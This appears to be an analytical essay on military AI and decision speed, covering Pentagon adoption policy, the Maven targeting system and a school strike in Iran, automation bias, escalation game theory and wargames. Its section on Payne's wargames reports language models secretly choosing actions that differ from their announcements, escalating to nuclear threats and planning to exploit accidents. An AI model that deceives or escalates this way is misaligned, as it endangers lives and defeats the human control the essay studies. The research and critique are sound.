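Advocates mostly stress the first use. *Optimizing the Management Structure for the Development of CJADC2*, from AFA, an association that supports the US Air Force, compares the project to the radar and control rooms that helped Britain win the Battle of Britain in 1940. But radar helped mainly by showing controllers where the raids were, so they did not have to keep fighters on patrol. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the value of good information than for the value of quick decisions.

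JADC2 also started with more conventional engineering than mosaic warfare. Federal News Network reported that the first links would have to be "stitched together by hand", whereas DARPA wanted links that forces could set up as needed.

In April 2025 GAO reported that the Pentagon had made modest progress but, six years in, had no framework for guiding investment or measuring progress. The services were working largely in isolation, which would probably deliver the capability much more slowly, "if at all". Overly strict classification kept people from sharing data, and the officials GAO interviewed knew of nobody working on a solution. CJADC2's leaders said such problems were beyond their remit. All three of GAO's recommendations were still open in July 2026. The Watch's *Joint force, allies make progress on command and control modernization* gave a more favourable account in April 2026.

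The Army's part, Next Generation Command and Control, has put prototypes into two divisions, according to Executive Gov. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that a simpler upgrade reached three divisions and part of a fourth in the 2026 financial year. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of the 2032 financial year, but GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) found that the Army lacked a detailed schedule or cost estimate. The first full set, for one division, will cost more than $1 billion.

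These audits cover management and deliveries and do not show how much faster commanders now decide. Without an agreed measure of progress, the Pentagon would also struggle to show this.

### The memorandum of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the US military to become an "AI-first" force. His six-page memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, sets up seven "Pace-Setting Projects". They range from drone swarms to AI assistants for three million military and civilian staff.

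Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He called cycle time and adoption rates "decisive variables" and ordered monthly reports on "deployment velocity" and "operational cycle-time", but did not define either measure.

The two are different kinds of speed. *Speed of adoption* is how soon a force gets new technology into use. *Speed of battlefield decisions* is how soon it chooses and acts in combat. Hegseth's orders mix them:

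| Order or project | What it would speed up | Kind of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to deploy new AI models within 30 days of public release | Replacing software | Adoption |
| Open Arsenal | Turning intelligence about enemy technology into weapons | Adoption |
| "Deployment velocity" metrics | Getting projects to users | Adoption |
| "Operational cycle-time" metrics | Probably the time a task takes in use | Battlefield decisions, in the combat projects |
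| Agent Network | Planning and strikes | Battlefield decisions |

A force can adopt AI quickly without making decisions quickly, and the reverse is also possible. It could take a month to install software that checks every target against a list of hospitals and adds ten minutes to each strike. It could also spend ten years testing a gun that fires within two seconds of detecting a missile. Even if the side that adopts AI sooner has an advantage, it does not follow that its commanders should decide sooner.

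The case for faster adoption is strong. Clark and colleagues write that while the United States spent 30 years developing the F-22 fighter, the Soviet Union and then Russia fielded six generations of the air defences it would have to face. According to The Cipher Brief's *Can the Pentagon Buy Faster Before the Next War Arrives?*, GAO expects a major weapons programme to take more than 12 years to deliver its first usable equipment, and notes that troops rely on older equipment for every month of delay.

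Hegseth also addressed one obstacle that GAO had found in CJADC2. Any office that refuses a data request from the Pentagon's chief AI office must now justify the refusal to a senior official within seven days.

Rushing into a programme can slow it down. Military Times' *Pentagon’s top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) reports that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered a fast-track scheme between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology. (The headline is wrong, since 12 years is the average total time, not the delay.) Shelby Oakley, a GAO director, said the immature technology was why the Pentagon was not fielding equipment faster.

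### From campaign planning to kill chains

Agent Network is the project closest to the older doctrines of speed. Its purpose is to develop AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

That phrase covers decisions with very different deadlines. If agents draft a campaign plan in a day instead of two weeks, officers can spend some of the other 13 days looking for mistakes, but shortening a kill chain from ten minutes to one leaves them less time to look. "Decision support" implies that a person decides, but "execution" does not necessarily imply that, and Hegseth did not specify which steps require human approval.

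Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, still applied. But Hegseth also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by law. The directive is policy, not law, and Hegseth left it unclear whether the board could waive any of it.

A cycle-time measure could also reward the wrong strikes. The quick strike on Mansur in 2003 would score very well on it, although the strike missed Saddam Hussein and killed civilians. Hegseth also ordered separate measures of "mission impact", which might reveal such failures if they count errors as well as successes.

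### "Imperfect alignment"

Hegseth told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, *alignment* means that a system pursues the goals its makers or users intend, but the word can also mean agreement on a plan among colleagues. Hegseth did not say which he meant, though the first seems more likely because the subject is AI.

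On that reading, the claim is too general. Suppose, using invented numbers, that another month of testing would remove a fault that has a one in ten chance of being present. For an office assistant, the delay might waste 1,000 hours of work, and the fault, if present, might waste 2,000. The expected loss from the fault is only 200 hours, so the office should start using the software now. For a targeting agent, ten soldiers might die because of the delay, while the fault, if present, might kill 200 people. The expected loss from the fault is then 20 lives, so the force should wait. The same fault rate leads to opposite answers in the two cases, but Hegseth applied one answer to every project.

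Hegseth's 30-day target makes this harder to manage. If a new model comes out every 60 days and enters service 30 days after release, testers who need 90 days will finish testing each model on the day its successor enters service. Giving testers early access would help, as would keeping the old model for the most dangerous tasks, though Hegseth wanted the latest models at every level of command.

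Critics have also questioned the idea of an arms race. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, objects that Hegseth assumed an arms race without arguing for one, and that nobody outside the AI companies can measure who is ahead. Blaze Media's *How the military is computing the killing chain* compares the fear of falling behind to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead that did not exist. A defender could answer that a country that waits for proof that it is behind may find out too late. That is a reason to speed up research and trials, but a much weaker reason to skip tests before combat.

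Another dispute concerned who sets the limits on military AI. Hegseth ordered AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". According to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AI company Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to watch Americans. Hegseth refused and sought to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. It is reasonable to want an elected government, not a supplier, to decide how its forces fight, but its own rules then have to set the limits.

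President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 changed the emphasis somewhat. It still calls for faster adoption, but *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) lists "assurance" among the memorandum's four pillars, meaning that AI must be reliable, steerable and controllable. The memorandum replaced an earlier presidential memorandum, not Hegseth's strategy, so officials must follow both. These can conflict when an agent shortens the kill chain but sometimes ignores instructions, because Hegseth's ranking of the risks is a reason to field it and the assurance pillar is a reason to hold it back. The overdue revision of Directive 3000.09 could settle the question for weapons.

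## Targeting speed in recent experiments and in the 2026 Iran war

Seven weeks after Hegseth told the armed forces to report on their cycle times, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American staffs prepared their target lists with the Maven Smart System, software that lets users handle most steps of a kill chain on one screen. Maven is a decision support system, so a person still formally approves each strike.

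### How Maven shortens the kill chain

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to the armed forces. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main industrial partner. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources through Maven in 2024. Image-recognition software finds likely targets in satellite pictures and drone video and marks them with yellow boxes. A user can select a target, compare the aircraft or missiles that could hit it, order the strike and watch the result. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

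*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists the steps that soldiers practise with Maven. The table combines this list with CSIS's description.

| Step | What the software does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Find and identify an object | Marks it in images | Confirm or reject the label |
| Establish what a site is used for | Collects existing records in one place | Check that the records are current |
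| Decide whether to strike | Passes the request up the chain of command | Judge the law, the risk to civilians and the political effects |
| Choose a weapon | Ranks options by time, distance and fuel | Pick one |
| Strike | Transmits the order | Approve it |
| Assess the result | Stores images and reports | Judge whether the strike worked |

The third step is the hardest to shorten. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that in British doctrine a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. A lawful strike may still turn a neighbour against the alliance, and no fixed rule determines whether the strike is worth that consequence. Accounts differ on how much of this step Maven already does. Air Force Times reports that Anthropic's model Claude, which runs inside Maven,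 ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. The New York Times (2026) describes a smaller role, in which Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

Much of the time that Maven saves was previously spent collecting data rather than thinking about targets. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, recalled that analysts used to spend about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. On those figures, an analyst who spent 100 minutes on a target had three minutes to think about it. If software did all the collecting, the analyst could spend ten minutes thinking about each target and still work ten times as fast.

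But an unnamed official quoted by CSIS credits image recognition with a tenfold gain in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold gain. If those gains multiply, an analyst would have two minutes per target, less than analysts used to spend thinking. Cukor's percentages were a rough recollection, and nobody has published measurements to support the official's figures, so this calculation only illustrates how a large enough speedup would cut time for analysis as well as clerical work.

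### Twenty people and two thousand

The claim that Maven lets 20 people do what once took 2,000 also comes from Probasco's study. Probasco compared a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps, working in exercises called Scarlet Dragon, with the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’*, a commentary published by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, wrongly describes this as the Army "reducing a team of 2,000 to just 20".

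She wrote that the small cell had matched the performance of the large one, but gave no measure of performance, such as targets per hour or the share of mistakes. She also did not make clear whether all 2,000 worked in the 2003 cell or many supported it from elsewhere. The exercise cell had outside help too, with software from at least 21 companies and satellite data from other units. It also sent its units practice targets, while the 2003 cell had to find people who were hiding. If "performance" meant speed, matching the 2003 cell would show little about accuracy, because American forces struck at Iraqi leaders 50 times that year without killing any of those they aimed at.

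A large saving in labour is still plausible because much of the old work was copying data from one machine to another, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as "a hundred times fewer people".

### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has published more specific results from three experiments it held in 2025, the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the first, held in April, officers and software developers spent two weeks in Las Vegas building prototypes to speed up battle management (CSIAC, *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions*).

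The second experiment took place in August. Its task was to choose the best available weapon for a target, according to BABL AI's *Air Force Experiment Shows AI Can Boost Speed and Accuracy* (2025). The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the programs produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams without software, at about the same accuracy. It also reports that two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

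That is about 300 solutions per problem, and an officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to review the solutions to one problem. He will therefore look only at the few that the software ranks highest, so the quality of the ranking matters more than the number of options. In one case only 70 per cent of a program's recommendations were valid, though the Air Force calculated that one adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent.

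The third experiment, in the autumn, tested whole plans. Indian Defense News' *U.S. Air Force Reveals AI Outperformed Human Planners* (2026) lists six software developers, along with planners from the United States, Canada and Britain. The tasks included planning airstrikes, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and defending a disabled ship. The human planners typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable. The programs took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best program's plans were viable, according to the U.S. Air Force.

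This is the strongest public evidence that software can make military planning both faster and more accurate, as a better sensor did for the radar operator in the earlier example. The time saved also leaves room for checking, since a planner who spent ten minutes examining the program's plan would still finish eight minutes sooner than one who wrote his own. However, the comparison favors the software because it sets the best program against people in general.

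Viability here covered factors such as fuel, timing, risk and routes. A plan can be sound on all of these and still send aircraft to the wrong building. In an exercise, the scenario's writers decide what is in each building, so an experiment like this cannot show how often real intelligence will be wrong.

### The first day of the Iran war

The American campaign began on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, cites unnamed officials on how American staffs prepared for that day. In past wars, they had needed hours to draw up a list of proposed targets. With Maven, they did much of this work in several minutes.

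Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, confirmed on 11 March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools", which he said could "turn processes that used to take hours and sometimes even days into seconds". Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* gives a fuller version of his statement, in which he added that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. Cooper did not specify which processes he meant, but he said the tools "sift through vast amounts of data", which suggests the early steps of the kill chain rather than the approval.

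CSIS calls 1,000 targets in a day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That estimate seems too high. When heavy bombing of Iraq began in March 2003, General Richard Myers, then the most senior American officer, announced that his forces would hit several hundred targets within hours. The number of targets hit on an opening day also depends on how many missiles and aircraft are in range and on target lists finished before the attack, so it measures the scale of the attack better than the speed of decisions.

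The planners hoped to paralyse Iran's armed forces before they could respond, which is the same idea as lock-out. The opening attack may well have weakened Iran's response, but it did not end the war. American forces were still striking Iran when Cooper spoke 11 days later.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Bloomberg counted more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that at least 175 had died. The Inquirer put the strike at around 10:45 a.m., but a teacher who survived remembered the first missile hitting at about 11:16, according to the monitoring group Airwars.

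The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful armed force. Just Security writes that the Iranians fenced it off from the base between 2013 and 2016, painted it in bright colours and added playgrounds. The US Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as a military target. In 2019 an American analyst recorded the changes, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The school had also had a public website for years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

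Officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry told Bloomberg that the intelligence was out of date and that the order for an overwhelming first day left less time to settle the target list. They also said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent information, though the officials could not explain why the staff expected this. Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school, though the officials were not sure that a review would have raised doubts.

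Nothing published shows that software chose the school independently. People had misclassified the site years earlier, the record went into Maven with many others, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported in March that its sources blamed people. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. Software could evidently have helped with this check before the strike, but its users assumed it was already doing the check, which it had not been assigned to do.

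The role of speed is also uncertain, because slow targeting has failed in the same way. In May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The targeting process was much slower and did not use AI, but the CIA mistook the embassy's location for that of a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy's old address. An intelligence officer had doubts, but they did not reach the right people in time.

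Haste and volume make such errors more likely to end in a strike. Suppose that one record in 200 wrongly marks a civilian site as military, and that reviewers catch four out of five of these. A list of 100 targets then produces 0.1 mistaken strikes on average, and a list of 1,000 produces one. If hurried reviewers catch only two out of five, the longer list produces three. A force that multiplies its targets by ten therefore needs much better records or better reviews to keep the number of mistaken strikes the same.

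### Minutes per target

The time available for reviewing each target is

minutes per target = reviewers × minutes each reviewer works / number of targets

Probasco reports that Army leaders hoped Maven would let firing units make 1,000 high-quality decisions in an hour about whether to choose or dismiss a target. The table applies the formula to that goal and to the first day's list in Iran. The Iran calculation assumes that a reviewer had 60 working hours before the attack, a figure invented for illustration.

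| Situation | Reviewers | Working time for each | Time per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army goal, one officer decides | 1 | 1 hour | 3.6 seconds |
| Army goal, shared by a cell of 20 | 20 | 1 hour | 72 seconds |
| 1,000 targets, civilian-harm team of one | 1 | 60 hours | 3.6 minutes |
| 1,000 targets, civilian-harm team of ten | 10 | 60 hours | 36 minutes |

An officer can read a label and press a button in 3.6 seconds, or look at one picture in 72 seconds. Comparing a site's current appearance with its record and looking up its address might take 15 minutes. Doing this for 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or a little over four people working 60 hours each. That is little staff time for a campaign of this size, and missile flight time does not rule it out, since a fixed building will still be there the next day. The deadline on 28 February came mainly from the decision to hit so many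 targets at once.

Fleeting targets leave less time to decide. C4ISRNET reported in 2024 that passing a target through the system took under a minute, and that speed matters when a missile launcher is about to drive away. A school building does not move, so a command that sets the same deadline for both needlessly shortens the time for deciding whether to strike the school.

### How well people check software

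Extra time helps only if people use it to check. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this with 80 students who flew a simulated aircraft and had to respond to events on its gauges. Half had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had only the gauges. Students followed the aid's wrong recommendations about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted them and the students knew the gauges were reliable.

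Both errors are forms of automation bias, the tendency that may also have affected Patriot crews in 2003. The first resembles what officials described at Central Command, where staff assumed a record was sound if Maven did not flag it. Adding a second person may not help much. In a later experiment by the same psychologists, pairs of students made these errors as often as students working alone. Training about the bias led students to follow fewer wrong recommendations, but they missed just as many events that the system had not mentioned.

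Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger test, published in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, then received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make an officer more likely to trust AI too much.

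None of these people faced a real target, and an officer who knows that lives depend on the answer may be more careful or just more rushed. The right incentives may help, since students made fewer of these errors when Skitka and her colleagues told them they would have to answer for their accuracy. Commands that report their cycle times to the Pentagon every month have to answer for their speed instead.

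### Target reviews in Gaza

The best-known claim about brief reviews in combat comes from an article by Yuval Abraham, published by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* in April 2024. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that software called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants early in the war that began in October 2023. One described spending about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers said they knew the software was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

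Reviewing 37,000 people at 20 seconds each takes 206 hours, so ten officers could finish in two long days. An error rate of 10 per cent would mean 3,700 people marked wrongly. Checking that a target is male could reveal that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not that the software had confused the militant with another man of the same name.

The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people its forces may attack. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would comply with international law and its own directives.

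The two accounts are partly compatible, since an army can require an independent examination and its officers can still spend only 20 seconds on it. But they conflict over whether the software's output served as a list of targets. The officers are anonymous, but several agree with one another. The military has an obvious interest in denying the charge and has not released records that would disprove it. Logs showing when each analyst opened and approved a file would do much to settle the matter.

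CNA's commentary goes further than Abraham's article by saying that Lavender and another system, Gospel, "have been programmed to accept" up to 100 civilian deaths for one suspected fighter. Abraham wrote that commanders set such limits and that the highest ones applied to senior Hamas leaders. If he is right, people made the decision to accept those deaths, and slower software would not have changed it.

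### What outsiders can verify

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university warned that a person's approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The experiments on automation bias support this warning. Cooper's assurance that people make the final decisions may be accurate, but it leaves out how long they take and how often they reject Maven's recommendations.

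The next day, UN investigators said they had reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime. They concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". The finding is not binding, and the Pentagon declined to comment on it.

Members of Congress have struggled to learn even basic facts. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school and whether a person had verified it, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth*. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Ansari, 2026) proposed that the Pentagon report on its use of AI in strikes on Iran between 28 February and 10 June. On 23 September, more Democrats wrote to defence officials, concerned that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it.

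Lawmakers said an officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the Minab report in April, Egypt Independent reported. In October, Hegseth's advisers were planning to hold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said the investigation was ongoing.

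The figures that would show whether faster targeting is also good targeting are not public. They include the share of the first day's 1,000 targets that the database identified correctly, the number of recommendations that officers rejected, and the time between a recommendation and its approval. For some strikes, the Pentagon may not have these figures either. An American airstrike killed a 20-year-old student in February 2024, and an official later said that AI had helped with the targeting for that set of strikes. CNA reports that the military now says it has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in a particular strike. Without a record of which strikes used AI, nobody can compare their error rates with those of strikes planned without it.

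## What happens when both sides speed up

Iran could not match the pace of the American strikes in 2026, so American commanders could largely choose how long to spend on each target. An opponent with equally fast software would give them less choice. The strongest argument for machine speed is that if such an opponent stops waiting for human approval first, the side that still waits will lose. The Cipher Brief argues that in some situations in cyber defence, human review is "the step that ensures we lose". *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) similarly warns that shrinking reaction times threaten to turn people in or on the loop into liabilities. In an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Rodriguez, Scharre recalled a blunter version of Robert Work's warning, in which rivals "go to Terminators" that decide badly but faster.

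For this argument to work, nobody has to want autonomous weapons. Each government only has to fear that the other will use them.

### The race as a game

Suppose Blue and Red each decide whether their weapons must wait for a person's approval. If only one side drops this requirement, it gains an advantage worth 4 points and the other side loses 4. But fast weapons sometimes attack by mistake, and an accidental war hurts both sides. When one side drops the requirement, each side's expected loss from accidents is 1 point. When both do, neither has the advantage, and the expected loss rises to 3 points each because the two systems can also trigger each other. In the table, Blue's result comes first.

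| | Red keeps approval | Red removes approval |
|---|---|---|
| Blue keeps approval | 0, 0 | −5, 3 |
| Blue removes approval | 3, −5 | −3, −3 |

If Red keeps approval, Blue gets 3 by removing its own and 0 by keeping it. If Red removes approval, Blue gets −3 by removing its own and −5 by keeping it. Blue therefore does better by removing approval in either case. Red faces the same choice, so both remove approval and get −3, though both would have preferred the 0 they would get if both kept it. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

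The result depends on the numbers, which are invented. Let A be the advantage of being the only fast side, C the damage from accidents when one side is automated, and D the damage when both are. If the opponent keeps human approval, a side does better by removing its own when A is greater than C. If the opponent has removed it, a side does better by doing the same when A is greater than D − C.

The choice reverses when the advantage, A, is smaller. If A is 0.5, each side does better by keeping approval whatever the other does, so neither has to trust the other. A may be very large for defence against a missile that is seconds away, but it is close to zero for a strike on a fixed building, which can wait for the review.

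Greater damage has the same effect. Between nuclear powers, C might be 5 and D might be 12. If A is still 4, a side that falls behind gets −9 by staying slow and −12 by catching up, so it should stay slow.

If C is 5 and D is 8, each side does best by copying the other. Blue should then keep approval as long as it thinks the chance that Red has removed it is below one half. An exaggerated report about Red's weapons could push Blue's estimate above that level. Writers in the United States and China often cite the other country's programmes as a reason to hurry. *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, likewise argues that AI's effect on stability depends as much on what a state believes the technology can do as on what it can actually do.

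The race argument therefore holds for only some weapons, and a government can decide separately for each. It also tends to overstate A, because of the speed-accuracy trade-off: a side that makes faster but worse decisions may not win at all. Any lead may also be short, since autonomy is mostly software, which is easy to copy and vulnerable to theft (Altmann and Sauer, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, 2017). A government that expects its opponent to catch up within a year should mainly compare 0 with −3, because it would get the 3 points only briefly. Some officials may already reason like this. Harvard's Belfer Center expects senior American policymakers to limit fully autonomous weapons in a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, partly because of the risk of escalation.

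### Flash war

In the game, two automated sides do more damage than one because each reacts to the other. Scharre calls the extreme case a *flash war*, in which automated systems escalate a conflict faster than people can intervene.

Altmann and Sauer describe how two swarms of armed drones might start fighting by mistake. The swarms are close together during a crisis, and the program controlling each one has to respond to signs of attack within a fraction of a second, because a swarm that waits may be destroyed. One program mistakes sunlight glinting off metal for a rocket flame and fires. The other detects a real attack and fires back, so the first now has good evidence that an attack is under way. Engineers cannot test beforehand how the two programs will interact, because neither side has the other's software.

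In Altmann and Sauer's best example, two booksellers' pricing programs drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million in April 2011. One program set its price slightly below the other's, and the other set its price about 27 per cent above the first's. Neither rule looks dangerous alone, but together they raised the price by about 27 per cent a round until one of the sellers noticed. At that rate, a $100 book passes $23 million in 52 rounds.

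Leaders in a military crisis might not notice escalation soon enough to stop it. If the opposing systems make one move every five seconds and the two governments need ten minutes to consult and agree to stop, 120 moves will pass first. A small change in the systems' rules decides whether a false alarm grows or dies out. After two minutes, the violence will have grown about tenfold if each move is 10 per cent stronger than the one before, but fallen to about 8 per cent of its original level if each is 10 per cent weaker.

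Real forces could not keep growing for 120 moves, because they would run out of weapons and many weapons take minutes to arrive. The example fits jamming, cyberattacks and drones already within range much better than armoured divisions or long-range missiles.

### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

Scharre compares this danger to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, as do Altmann and Sauer. The main American share indices fell by several per cent within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. American regulators traced the start to one large automated sale of futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price later. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. An automatic circuit breaker then stopped trading in those futures for five seconds, and when trading resumed, prices steadied and began to rise.

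The crash shows that programs can interact in ways that none of their owners intended, but it is a less useful guide to how a flash war would end. A market authority can impose the same pause on everyone, but no such authority stands above two countries at war. If Blue alone pauses for five seconds, Red may use that time to attack. Exchanges also cancelled many of the most extreme trades afterwards, which is impossible with losses such as a sunk ship. Regulators have plenty of experience to learn from, because trading programs interact every day and, as Altmann and Sauer note, small crashes are common. But two countries' swarms might interact for the first time in a crisis.

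The comparison with automated trading overstates the danger of war in one respect, because a drone has to fly to its target and can explode only once, while a trading program can sell thousands of contracts in a second.

### Wargames with autonomous weapons

RAND ran a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a study of conventional conflict. Human players commanded forces that included AI and autonomous systems, and could choose how much autonomy to give those systems. Some players used these settings to signal resolve, much as a government might put its forces on alert. The systems' speed then led to escalation that the players had not intended.

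The signalling is worrying because it gives leaders a reason to remove human approval when a mistake would be most dangerous. RAND also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. But RAND called the study exploratory and asked for more games. One game can reveal a way for things to go wrong but not how likely that is, and its designers had to guess how future weapons would behave.

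CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports crisis simulations from early 2023 that followed the design of a randomised trial. The level of AI capability had no observable effect on players' strategies, and players generally tried to combine several instruments of power. This is reassuring about how leaders might plan, but it doesn't contradict RAND's result, which concerned what happened after players handed some decisions to machines.

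A real incident in 2016 unfolded slowly and without bloodshed. China seized an American underwater drone, calling it a hazard to navigation, and the United States called the seizure unlawful. The American research organisation CNA uses the case in *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* to show that the rules for such vehicles are still unclear. CNA also thinks governments may be more willing to attack when no crew is at risk. In this case, though, the absence of a crew probably made the dispute easier to settle, and China returned the drone within days.

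### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) replaced the human players with language models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led fictional nuclear powers in 21 games lasting 329 turns in total. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to full strategic nuclear war. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only descriptions of the options, not the scores.

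Nine games had no explicit deadline but ended after at most 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines in their scenarios. GPT-5.2 changed the most. Without a deadline, it lost all four games against other models, and its median peak on the scale was 175, the level of nuclear posturing. With a deadline, it won six of eight, and its median peak was 900, above the threshold Payne used for threats of strategic nuclear strikes. Claude Sonnet 4 won all six games against other models without a deadline, but only two of six with one.

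If deadlines made no difference, all six of GPT-5.2's wins would fall in the deadline games only about 3 per cent of the time. That suggests deadlines had an effect, but Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate them from the scenarios containing them. The deadline games included one about fear of a first strike and one about a regime's survival, either of which might lead a model to escalate even without a deadline. Playing the same scenario with and without a deadline would help separate the two effects.

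These deadlines also limited the number of turns, but not the time to think within each one. The models completed all their steps before acting, and both sides moved at once, so neither could gain by deciding sooner. The results therefore provide little evidence about haste. They are more relevant to a leader who believes his chance to act is about to disappear, which was the problem with vulnerable nuclear missiles and with Van Riper's fleet attack.

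Payne also added random accidents that replaced a model's choice with a more violent one. Only that model was told about the accident. GPT-5.2 never chose full strategic nuclear war, but accidents twice raised its choices to that level, from scores of 725 and 950. Players have less room for error as they escalate toward the top of the scale. Some models planned to exploit their own accidents, which might make them look reckless to an opponent.

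No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After moves at the nuclear level, opponents de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. But the models had assigned roles and positions to win, and one scenario included a warning to a player that the opportunity might not come again. The lack of concessions may partly reflect those instructions.

Payne's results fit the earlier findings he summarises, which came from older models. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate. Lamparth and colleagues found models more aggressive than human experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China, though the results depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. Payne has published his code, but nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the deadline effect yet. Writers at War on the Rocks want researchers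 to calibrate AI players and run controlled games many times, to "move beyond anecdote". Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. His games are better evidence about the advice such models might give than about weapons that react within seconds.

### Replies from advocates

Advocates of faster systems can answer that speed also prevents wars. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) treats autonomous weapons as part of deterrence between the United States and China. If a defender can respond within seconds, a surprise attack is less likely to succeed, so an opponent has less reason to try one. An automatic response may also be more believable than a threat that a frightened leader might not carry out. Payne cites experiments suggesting that automation makes nuclear threats more credible.

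The automation that makes a threat believable also makes it hard to call off after a false alarm. RAND's game also suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. Altmann and Sauer expect swarms to reward the side that attacks first, since they are cheap, hard to stop and put few soldiers at risk. Whether speed deters therefore depends on whether it helps the defender more than the attacker.

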